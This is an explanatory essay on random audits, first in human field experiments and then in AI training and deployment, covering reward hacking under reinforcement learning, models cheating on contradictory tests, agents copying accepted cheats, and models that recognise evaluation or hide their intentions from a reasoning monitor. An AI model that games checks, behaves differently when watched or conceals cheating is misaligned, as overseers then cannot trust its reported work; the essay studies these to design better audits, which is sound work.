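Auditors under the reform were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the reform than at other plants. So the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the programme.

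Six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which face the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

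The experiment can't show how much of this came from the 20% re-check rate, because all the reformed plants got the same package. In the payoff model, random assignment and central pay reduce the gain from a false report, because a lenient auditor can't win more business from the plant. Re-checks create a chance of getting caught, and accuracy pay adds a loss. Duflo and colleagues argue that re-checks alone would provide weak incentives if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still be valuable.

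When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that the re-checks worked better once they affected pay, although something else could have changed at the same time.

If the engineers re-checked 20% of visits and chose them independently, an auditor who falsified all 30 of a year's visits to ten plants would have about a 0.1% chance of avoiding every re-check.

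### Road projects in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) isolated the effect of audits more cleanly, but it tested guaranteed audits rather than random audits at a low rate. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with government money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that they would definitely be audited.

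To find out how much money went missing, Olken's engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. The team also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. They built short test roads to see how much material is normally lost without theft.

In villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain to be audited. This difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A broader measure that includes drains and retaining walls gives a difference of 9.1 points, which meets the standard. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because one version of the analysis for roads alone gives only 4.8 points.

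The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections by the auditors. Villages that had an audit during construction as well as afterwards did no better than those still waiting for their only audit when the engineers measured the road.

About a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or badly run tenders. Prosecutions were rare, and the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings to a public meeting. In the payoff model, even an audit rate of 100% fails to deter theft if auditors can seldom prove it or the penalty is small.

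Olken also tested monitoring by villagers, sending them hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average reduction in missing money was small and statistically insignificant.

Guaranteed audits still paid for themselves. According to J-PAL's *Controlling Corruption*, a briefing from a poverty research centre at MIT, each audit cost $500 and left the village $245 better off after all costs. The experiment tested no audit rates between 4% and 100%, so it can't show whether 20% or 50% would have been better value.

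### Tax audits in Denmark

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe a Danish experiment on more than 40,000 taxpayers that varied the announced odds of an audit while leaving the rest of the tax system unchanged. Tax officers thoroughly audited a random half of the taxpayers and deliberately did not audit the others. The following year, randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups received a letter threatening an audit, with a stated chance of either 50% or 100%.

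Both the earlier audits and the letters increased the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected the income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax authority, where the audits had found almost no evasion.

This pattern fits the payoff model well. The tax authority can detect a false wage figure without a special audit because it contradicts the employer's report. Income from odd jobs leaves no such record, so the chance of an audit matters much more. The same reasoning suggests that random checks of human graders add most where there is no other record to compare against, such as when graders judge whether an argument is sound, and add less where a computer can already verify the answer.

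The letters stated odds far above a normal audit rate, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an increase from, say, 1% to 2%.

### When a machine does the checking

People may respond differently when a machine does the checking. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested this with 170 students at a German university. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One student per session won a prize of €15 times the reported number, subject to a check. Almost every card was a 2, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

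The chance of a check rose with the reported number, from 10% for a 1 to 60% for a 6. A false report didn't always bring a penalty, but larger lies were more likely to. A winner with a 2 would get €30 for an honest report. Claiming a 6 instead would bring €90 with 60% probability and €15 otherwise, an average of €60. Smaller lies paid less on average, so students who cared only about their expected winnings should all have claimed a 6.

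In some sessions the experimenter carried out the check, and in others an algorithm did. The odds and penalties were always the same, but only half of the groups knew them:

| Checker and rules | Honest | Smaller lie | Claimed a 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, rules disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, rules hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

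When students knew the rules, it made no clear difference whether a human or a machine did the checking. When the rules were hidden, those who lied to the machine told bigger lies than those who lied to the human. The share of students who lied didn't differ significantly between the four groups.

The comparison between human and machine under hidden rules is fragile because it rests on 17 liars in one group and 22 in the other and is only just statistically significant. The effect of hiding the machine's rules is much clearer. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people may see lying to a human as wrong but lying to an opaque machine as a gamble, though the experiment didn't test this directly. A person still looked at the card in the machine sessions. Students who got caught also went home with some money, unlike most people who fail a real audit.

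An organisation that uses software to check its human graders should probably tell them how the checks work, but not which items it will select.

The experiment also contradicts the payoff model because about half of the students told the truth, although the biggest lie would have doubled their expected winnings. Dislike of risk may explain some of this, since the students who lied reported a greater willingness to take risks. But many people seem to have a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on audits. The model's deterrence threshold is higher than they need, so an employer who assumes that everyone cheats whenever it is profitable will pay for more checks than necessary.

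### Misjudged odds, unchecked routes and fading effects

The payoff model predicts that audits work better when people have more to lose, and this holds up fairly well. In Indonesia, audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in those villages. A head who isn't up for election soon can more easily ignore a bad report at a village meeting.

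The Gujarat experiment also provides some evidence that people respond to the audit rate they expect. Near the end, engineers began to re-check some of the ordinary plants without warning. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at one of these plants then reported more accurately at ordinary plants. Their reports on the reformed plants didn't improve, presumably because they already expected re-checks there. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative, but it suggests that people who have never seen a check may assume there are none, whatever the official policy.

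Cheating can also move to whatever the auditors don't examine. The Indonesian auditors inspected the road and the accounts, but not whether the workers were related to the officials in charge. In villages that were certain to be audited, more of the project's jobs went to officials' relatives. Olken notes that this could be innocent, for example if officials believed relatives would work harder. If officials hired relatives as a substitute for theft, the fall in missing money overstates the fall in corruption. To predict such a shift, a model needs to include several ways to cheat, not just a single gain and a single audit rate. A grader might similarly assign scores carefully, because somebody compares them, but copy the written feedback from one essay to the next.

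Deterrence may also fade as people learn what happens when they fail a check. During the first year in Gujarat, when auditors faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy, the pollution they reported at the reformed plants fell from season to season. Duflo and colleagues attribute the fall to cleaner plants, and the survey after the experiment supports them. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, and the plants are unlikely to have become dirtier at that moment. Part of the earlier fall may therefore have come from auditors becoming less careful after they noticed that nothing happened to inaccurate colleagues.

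None of these field experiments lasted long enough to establish how quickly deterrence fades. The Gujarat reform ran for two years, the Danish study measured how an audit affected the following year's tax return, and each Indonesian village built one road.

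## Do audits deter AI systems?

Audits can affect an AI system's behaviour both during training and in use. During training, catching a case of gaming changes the model's reward, which changes how it behaves later. Once the model is in use, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed, so it can respond only to what people tell it about checks or what it infers from the text in front of it.

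In training, the actual audit rate matters, and the model needn't know that audits exist. In use, only the apparent rate matters.

### Random audits that were too rare

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* tests audits during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A cheap verifier scores every answer, but the model can interfere with its tests. A strong verifier runs the real tests on some of the answers that the cheap one accepted. Both verifiers are programs, but the strong one stands in for any check that costs too much to run on every answer, such as human review.

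In the main experiment, a small open model called Qwen3-4B solved programming problems from the website LeetCode. It was already gaming the cheap verifier in 24% of its answers when the 40 audited training steps began. An accepted answer earned 3.5, and code that compiled but failed the tests earned 0.5. If the strong verifier caught a gamed answer, the reward dropped to −2.5. Gaming therefore earned, on average,

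3.5 × (1 − p) − 2.5 × p = 3.5 − 6p

Gaming earns more on average than the 0.5 points for an honest failure until the audit rate, p, reaches 50%. The deterrence threshold is also 50%, because successful gaming earns 3 points more than an honest failure and getting caught earns 3 points less. Only 33% of accepted answers were checked in the experiment, so gaming still earned about 1.5 points on average.

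The model answered each problem 16 times, and those 16 answers formed a group. The experiment compared several ways of choosing which accepted answers to check:

| Answers checked by the strong verifier | Gamed answers in the last ten steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 53% |
| A random third, chosen one by one | 46% to 56% |
| A random third, chosen as whole groups | 36% to 52% |
| A third, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes | near zero |

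The ranges cover three runs each. Random audits failed, as expected from the threshold. Low-pass auditing (last row) succeeded within about ten steps. It used about half as many checks as the random methods because the budget was a share of accepted answers, which became less common as the gaming disappeared. On new problems, models trained with random group audits gamed 49% to 62% of their answers, compared with at most 0.3% for models trained with low-pass auditing.

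### Why low-pass auditing worked

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are gamed and the other 12 fail. The average reward is 1.25, and the gamed answers score 2.25 above it. If the strong verifier catches all four, the average drops to −0.25 and the gamed answers score 2.25 below it, so the audit exactly reverses the incentive to game.

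If such groups are audited at random at rate p, the expected push is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times its unaudited size, so it disappears when p is 50%, as before. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty no longer matters here as long as caught answers earn less than failures. A penalty of −100 reverses the push no more strongly than one of −2.5.

A heavier penalty therefore can't reliably make up for fewer checks, although it does in Becker's model of crime. With a penalty of −11.5 and an audit rate of 40%, gaming earns −2.5 on average, far less than failing. Whole-group audits still didn't suppress gaming in either of two runs.

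Low-pass auditing works because the push towards a gamed answer is strongest when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of K answers where k pass and the rest fail, the advantage of a passing answer is

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

For groups of 16:

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

If one group has 4 gamed answers, another has 12, and all other answers in both groups fail, the total push towards gaming is the same in each group, since 4 × 1.68 and 12 × 0.56 both come to about 6.7. Checking the 4 accepted answers in the first group reverses its push, which cancels the push from the second. This is an audit rate of 25%, because the two groups have 16 accepted answers in total. Random group audits would need a rate of 50% to achieve the same balance.

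Real groups also contain honest solutions, which complicates the balance. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* calculated the total push at the start of each run, after allowing for audits. Its sign correctly predicted what happened to gaming in 33 of 39 runs.

Caught answers still need a penalty, because correcting their score alone is a weak deterrent, as concluded earlier. If a caught answer earns 0.5, like any other failure, all 16 answers in the first example have the same reward and provide no training signal. Gamed answers that escape the audit continue to earn 3.5. With caught answers scored at 0.5, auditing the low-pass groups left 46% of answers gamed. Even checking every accepted answer left between 1% and 21% gamed in three runs, while the same checks with a penalty of −2.5 eliminated successful gaming.

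Low-pass auditing is targeted, so the cases it catches can't be used to estimate how common gaming is. To estimate the rate, the researchers ran the strong verifier on every answer and kept the extra results out of training.

### Scaling up the penalty

Another remedy is to divide the correction by the audit rate, much as in inverse-probability weighting. In the paper's test on arithmetic puzzles, a pass earned 1.2, a failure 0.2 and a caught answer −0.8 before scaling, so the correction for a caught answer was 2 points. At an audit rate of 28%, the scaled reward for a caught answer is 1.2 − 2/0.28, or −5.94. Gaming then earns −0.8 on average, the same as if the strong verifier checked every answer.

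The scaled penalty gives the right average reward, but individual rewards vary widely. The reward for a gamed answer has a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with 0.9 under the ordinary penalty, although a pass is worth only 1 point more than a failure. At an audit rate of 1%, the standard deviation under the scaled penalty would be about 20.

When training did not divide by the standard deviation, the scaled penalty brought gaming below 1%, but the model's solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than after low-pass auditing. Checking every accepted answer gave results within about two points of low-pass auditing, so the loss probably comes from noise rather than the incentive itself.

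With the division, the scaled penalty left 19% of answers gamed in the one run that tried it. An extreme reward for one answer makes every other answer in the group look good by comparison. If a group has four gamed answers and four honest failures, and the audit catches one gamed answer, that answer gets an advantage of −2.42. The three uncaught ones get +0.59 each, and the honest failures get only +0.17 each.

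Low-pass auditing also worked less well with small budgets. On the programming problems, it worked at an audit rate of 20% but failed at 10%, leaving at least 40% of answers gamed. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10% audit rate cut gaming to 2% about halfway through the run, but gaming was back at 10% by the end and reached 45% within ten more steps. Roughly tripling the corrections after the division by the standard deviation did work at the 10% audit rate, in a single run.

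### What would change with human checkers

The reward calculation is the same whoever does the checking, but people are slower. A run took about two hours, and one of the arithmetic training runs had a budget of about 1,500 checks, which would take a person about 25 hours at a minute each. Training would have to pause for the checks, or the model would have to learn from verdicts on answers that an older version of it had produced.

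*Audit Where Hacks Pay* assumes that the strong verifier never errs. Human checkers would miss some gaming, which would push the threshold for random audits above 50%.

Checkers' blind spots are even more dangerous with AI systems. A person who submits work may never discover what the checkers miss, but a model can learn to exploit it without deliberately looking for it. The model produces thousands of answers during training, and whatever gets rewarded is reinforced, so training would shift it towards the kinds of gaming that checkers can't recognise.

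The experiments tested small models on two tasks, over short periods that began after gaming had appeared. It isn't known whether the gaming would return in longer training.

### Why the training record can't replace audits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the rewards and answers produced during training can't reveal wrongly accepted answers if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. In that case, developers can't catch these errors by watching the training record for warning signs instead of running audits.

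If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the model gets the same rewards as it would if those answers were correct, so training produces the same record. Any alarm based on that record will therefore go off just as often when there are no wrong answers to find.

The same reasoning rules out a correction based on the record alone, even with more data from the same verifier. If the right and wrong answers among those the verifier accepts were swapped, the record would stay the same. An update that reduces errors in the original case would therefore reduce correct answers in the swapped case.

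The proof doesn't cover a person who reads an accepted answer and notices the tampering, because that person has information from outside the verifier. An audit supplies such information, and Moya and colleagues show that checking some of the accepted answers can be enough. Their method uses the audited answers to estimate which changes to the model make errors more likely, then adjusts the model in the opposite direction. If this correction is stronger than the verifier's pressure towards errors, errors become rarer and correct answers more common. In their language model experiment, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

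The method may be hard to use in practice. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tried the original version on its arithmetic task, but it ruined the model within one step, so the researchers had to adapt the method.

### Training the auditor as well

Agarwal and colleagues trained the auditor along with the model it audits. The equilibrium in their theory isn't generally stable, so they changed the rewards during training instead of looking for one fixed set.

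Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small programming model. One, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the program and either let it through or wrote a test that it predicted the program would fail. After each of 80 rounds, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently given good results on separate problems.

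The researchers counted an incorrect program as a hallucination and measured how often one occurred among all responses:

| Training method | Hallucinations at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards (two versions) | 59.8% and 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate started at 61.9%. The result with changing rewards is 52% below the best alternative. An auditor made little difference while the rewards were fixed, so the benefit seems to come from adjusting them.

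The 52% result is weaker evidence about audits than it looks. Each method was run only once. During training, real tests determined whether each program was correct, so the method didn't save any checks. A solver can reduce its hallucinations by declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the hallucination rate was 57%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions, but the solver declined much more often and solved fewer problems. The programs it did write were more often correct, so declining more often doesn't explain the whole improvement.

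### Telling a model that someone will check

A notice about checks is the simplest way to influence a model that is already in use. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. No honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Adding one sentence to the instructions had a large effect on the same 60 tasks:

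| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special code just to pass the tests | 1 |

The sentences had no clear effect on the model's success at ordinary versions of the tasks. The last sentence worked best, even though it doesn't mention checks. Notices about checks may therefore work partly by reminding the model of a rule, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of possible detection.

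Ghosh also tested whether the model would move its cheating out of sight. Along with the notice about recording, the model got an extra tool falsely described as unrecorded. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the notice, and didn't use the extra tool to write any of those cheats. The sample was large enough to rule out a return to the original level of cheating, but could easily have missed a shift half that size.

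Other models respond less consistently. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used similar tasks and told some models that a human auditor would review every change to a file:

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
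| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

Two Claude models never cheated, with or without the notice. One of them, Sonnet 5.5, cheated on over a third of the tasks in Ghosh's experiment, so a model's behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another. In the planned test across five models, the notice's effect wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The results for individual models are exploratory, and Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini later.

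A clearer instruction worked much better than the threat of an audit. When the researchers told the models that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of them cheated in 280 attempts.

Both experiments compare a notice with no notice. They can't show whether a model would behave differently if the stated chance of a check were 20% instead of 2%, so they don't establish how high that chance must be to deter models in use.

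### Punishing an agent that doesn't learn

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, varied how certain detection was but did not give the agents odds. They simulated a town of ten AI agents, all using the same Grok model, who could work, talk, steal or attack each other. Agents could report crimes, and the simulation punished the offender if a report was proven. In some runs, proof was about as likely as in New South Wales, and the researchers told the agents in their instructions that a reported crime "may be proven". In others, a signed record proved every genuine report, and the researchers told the agents this too.

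One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments. It had instructions to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, not as a drawback. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

The other agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. The instructions changed along with the proof, so what the agents were told may alone have caused the drop. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the recording system they tested.

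The punishments were also too weak to outweigh the gains from crime. The researchers roughly calculated that a typical crime gained an agent 80 points of influence and a proven report lost it 210. The chance of punishment therefore had to exceed 38% to deter crime, but agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even an agent that weighed gains and losses perfectly would have had reason to continue.

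Agents may also be slow to notice that enforcement has stopped. In a later experiment, a dishonest host rejected all 42 genuine complaints while the agents were still being told in their instructions that reported crimes would be proven. Agents from the other organisations complained more on the second day than on the first, though they also suffered more crimes. An operator therefore can't assume agents will learn the real audit rate from experience, as people might.

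Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a milder penalty in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. AI merchants wrote product listings in a simulated market, and customer complaints about false claims lowered their ratings and sales. The merchants ran on older models, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini. The penalty alone barely changed how often they made up product features.

Merchants made up far fewer claims when a drop in their rating was followed by a note prompting them to reconsider what might have reduced their sales. When the notes stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect. Without memory, merchants resumed making up claims once their ratings recovered.

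Explaining the link between false claims, ratings and sales in the instructions changed the merchants' written reasoning more than their behavior. About half of the claims they added were still false. A note that explicitly stated the honesty rule made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. Yang and colleagues rejected that version because they wanted to study self-interest, but a marketplace would have no reason to reject it.

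Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that deployed agents are also hard to sanction because they lack a persistent identity. A developer can copy a punished agent, alter it slightly and release it with a clean record. Tracing a bad outcome to one agent can be hard too when several contributed.

Some sanctions work even if the agent doesn't respond to them. Taking away its tools or removing it from the system limits the harm it can do. Fines and lost contracts can also deter the company that runs the agent, if the company can't escape them by renaming the product.

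### When agents copy a cheat that was caught

Showing AI agents what others were caught doing can encourage them to do the same, whereas punishing people can deter others who hear about it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. The agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

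When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected.

The label matters because agents often take acceptance as permission. But they can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution passes. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied a cheat.

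Warnings from honest agents helped more than rejection labels did. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The habit can also carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on 70% of new problems, while agents that had started with an empty record did so on 32%. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Removing caught cheats from shared records and restarting the agents that saw them therefore seems safer than adding a label, although Vaid didn't test that combination.

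Cheating can spread among AI agents faster than people can check their work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automated grader. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs for the other 34. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and reused them.

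A random check of 10% of accepted proofs would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of those 34. At 2%, the chance would have been about 50%. But the check would have helped stop the spread only if it had been finished within the 27 minutes. Where agents build on each other's work, it may be better to keep each new result out of the shared library until the lottery has been run and, if the result is selected, the check is complete.

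### Can a model tell which cases get audited?

A model that recognises audited cases could behave well on those and game the rest. This concern is partly realistic. Ghosh cites earlier research in which models often recognised when they were being evaluated, and some behaved differently when they inferred that they were being observed. In 35% of the cheating cases in Ozer and Nti's experiment, the model's reasoning addressed whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

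Audit results can be misleading even if the AI system has no plan to deceive. If all the audited cases in training share some feature, such as an unusual format, training may reduce gaming only where that feature appears. The audits would then show steady improvement while gaming continued in other cases.

If auditors choose cases at random after the work is finished, nothing in an eligible task can reveal whether the model's answer will be checked. A model may, however, recognize special test cases by how they differ from ordinary work.

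Choosing which decisions to audit at random doesn't stop a model from distinguishing settings with audits from settings without them. If people audit a model only during training, or only in one product, it may behave differently elsewhere. The random sample must therefore include real work from every setting where the results matter.

Random selection also doesn't stop a model from learning what checkers overlook. Ghosh cites a 2025 study in which researchers rewarded a model for avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. A random audit can select such a case, but the checker may still pass it.

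The protection also disappears if the chance of an audit depends on what the model reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that report which factors caused an outcome. When what they reported could raise the chance of an audit, the models left out real causes more often. A simulated agent that always followed its incentives reported honestly again once every report had a minimum chance of an audit, regardless of its content. Language models responded strongly to incentives spelled out in their instructions, and less to incentives they had to infer from feedback over several rounds.

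## How should a limited review budget be spent?

Human checks can measure a grader's error, deter gaming and correct individual mistakes. The best checks for one purpose are often poor for another, so a team with a fixed budget has to decide which purposes to prioritize. It may also need fewer human checks if an automated judge can help measure the grader's error.

### When an automated judge makes measurement cheaper

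Automated graders can save a lot of money by making decisions that people would otherwise make, as they do in Texas, but they don't necessarily make measurement cheaper. Suppose a company wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are good. It can pay people to check a random sample. Or it can have a language model judge a large sample, pay people to measure that judge's sensitivity and specificity, and correct the judge's pass rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

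In October 2026, Choi and colleagues worked out when the second route is cheaper. With B human checks and M judge verdicts, the corrected estimate has a variance of about A/B + D/M, where

A = [θ√(Se(1 − Se)) + (1 − θ)√(Sp(1 − Sp))]² / J²

D = r(1 − r) / J²

As before, θ is the share of good work, r is the judge's pass rate, Se and Sp are its sensitivity and specificity, and J is Se + Sp − 1. A reflects the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which only human checks can reduce. D reflects the uncertainty about its pass rate, which more verdicts can reduce. If a human check costs c_H and a judge verdict costs c_L, and the company divides its money between them in the best way, the judge saves money when

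(√A + √(D × c_L / c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

The right-hand side is the variance of a single human verdict. The required precision cancels out, so it doesn't affect which route is cheaper.

For the grader in the running example, A is 0.140 and D is 0.352. If a human check costs $5 and a judge verdict costs 1.7 cents, the price given earlier for GPT-6 Astra, the left-hand side is 0.168 and the right-hand side is 0.202, so using the judge cuts the cost by 17%. The judge saves money as long as a human check costs more than about $1.08. If a check cost 20 cents, using the judge would cost about 50% more than using people alone.

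Most judges that Choi and colleagues tested did worse than this. They had eight models assess each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than direct random auditing, even if the judge's verdicts cost nothing. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pair did. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, cut the number of labels by 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as auditing without a judge.

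With the cost of verdicts included, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55. These figures somewhat favor the judges because they assume that people can label the ideal numbers of good and bad answers without paying to find them first.

However, the result depends on the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Chen and colleagues proved is less precise in large samples than the prediction-powered method. The 6 out of 56 figure is therefore stronger evidence against using judges with this correction than against using judges in general.

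Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the cheapest audit rate for the prediction-powered method. For pass-or-fail verdicts and a judge with error rate e, it is

p = √( (c_L / c_H) × e / (θ(1 − θ) − e) )

In the running example, this comes to 6.9% of the judged answers. The three approaches then cost the following for a margin of two points on the share of good work:

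| Method | Human checks | Judge verdicts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 1,936 | none | $9,700 |
| Judge with Rogan–Gladen | 1,473 | 40,000 | $8,000 |
| Judge with the prediction-powered method | 1,180 | 17,200 | $6,200 |

The prediction-powered method also lowers the break-even price of a human check from $1.08 to about 13 cents. But if the judge's error rate is θ(1 − θ) or higher, this basic version saves no money, whatever a human check costs. When 90% of the work is good, θ(1 − θ) is 9%, so a judge that errs 11.7% of the time would be too inaccurate to help.

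In an experiment on Chatbot Arena, Angelopoulos and colleagues combined a cheap rater with an expensive one and reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget the expensive rater alone would have needed. The expensive rater was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict Gemini's votes, so savings on human labels may be smaller. Savings were also smaller when the researchers had to spend the first 200 expensive labels on estimating how good the cheap rater was.

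A team that has already started can check how it splits its budget between expensive labels and cheap judge scores with a rule from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). At the best split, the share of the variance that comes from calibrating the judge equals the share of the budget spent on expensive labels. In one of the paper's experiments, which used 50 expensive labels and 1,000 cheap scores, calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance but only about 44% of the spending, so a larger share of the budget should have gone to expensive labels. Even so, this design ranked the systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything, so it may have been good enough for choosing between them.

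### How many human and machine ratings to buy

Kim turns the same trade-off into a sample-size formula for a two-stage study, in which a machine rates every item and people rate a random subset. Start with n*, the number of human ratings that would be enough without a machine. With N machine ratings, the number of human ratings required is

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

where R² is the squared correlation between human and machine ratings. If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, then 2,000 machine ratings reduce the human ratings to 65. However many more machine ratings the team buys, it will always need at least n*(1 − R²) human ones, which is 60 here.

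Whether the larger machine sample is worthwhile depends on what people cost. At 1.7 cents per machine rating, these plans are all equally precise:

| Machine ratings | Human ratings | Total cost at $5 per human rating | Total cost at 20 cents per human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | $1,000 | $40 |
| 400 | 93 | $472 | $25 |
| 2,000 | 65 | $359 | $47 |

R² has to come from a pilot, and Kim warns that small or unrepresentative pilots can overestimate it. If the true R² were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the plan with 65 human ratings would be only as precise as 126 human ratings alone, and its margin of error would be 26% wider than intended. Planning with a lower R² than the pilot suggests protects against this at little cost.

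### Which decisions to check

Random sampling leaves room to check some kinds of decision more often than others. Suppose the auditor divides the decisions into groups, or strata, and group j has Nⱼ decisions and an error rate of eⱼ. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, sets the number of checks in each group in proportion to

Nⱼ × √(eⱼ(1 − eⱼ))

The square root is the standard deviation of a single check. It is largest when the error rate is 50% and falls to zero when the grader is always right or always wrong. There is little point in paying for a check whose result is already known.

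The earlier audit with 20,000 doubtful and 80,000 confident decisions had error rates of 40.5% and 4.5%. A budget of 2,000 checks gives these margins for the overall error rate:

| Allocation | Doubtful checks | Confident checks | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | about 400 | about 1,600 | ±1.41 points |
| In proportion to size | 400 | 1,600 | ±1.26 points |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±1.19 points |
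| Neyman | 744 | 1,256 | ±1.16 points |

With Neyman allocation, about 1,350 checks would match the precision of 2,000 in a simple random sample, which would save about $3,250 at $5 a check.

Equal allocation did well here because the small group was also the uncertain one, but it can do badly when groups differ a lot in size. When Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence, most fell into the most confident groups. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.46 when checks were proportional to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true accuracies. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was much worse than not grouping the answers at all.

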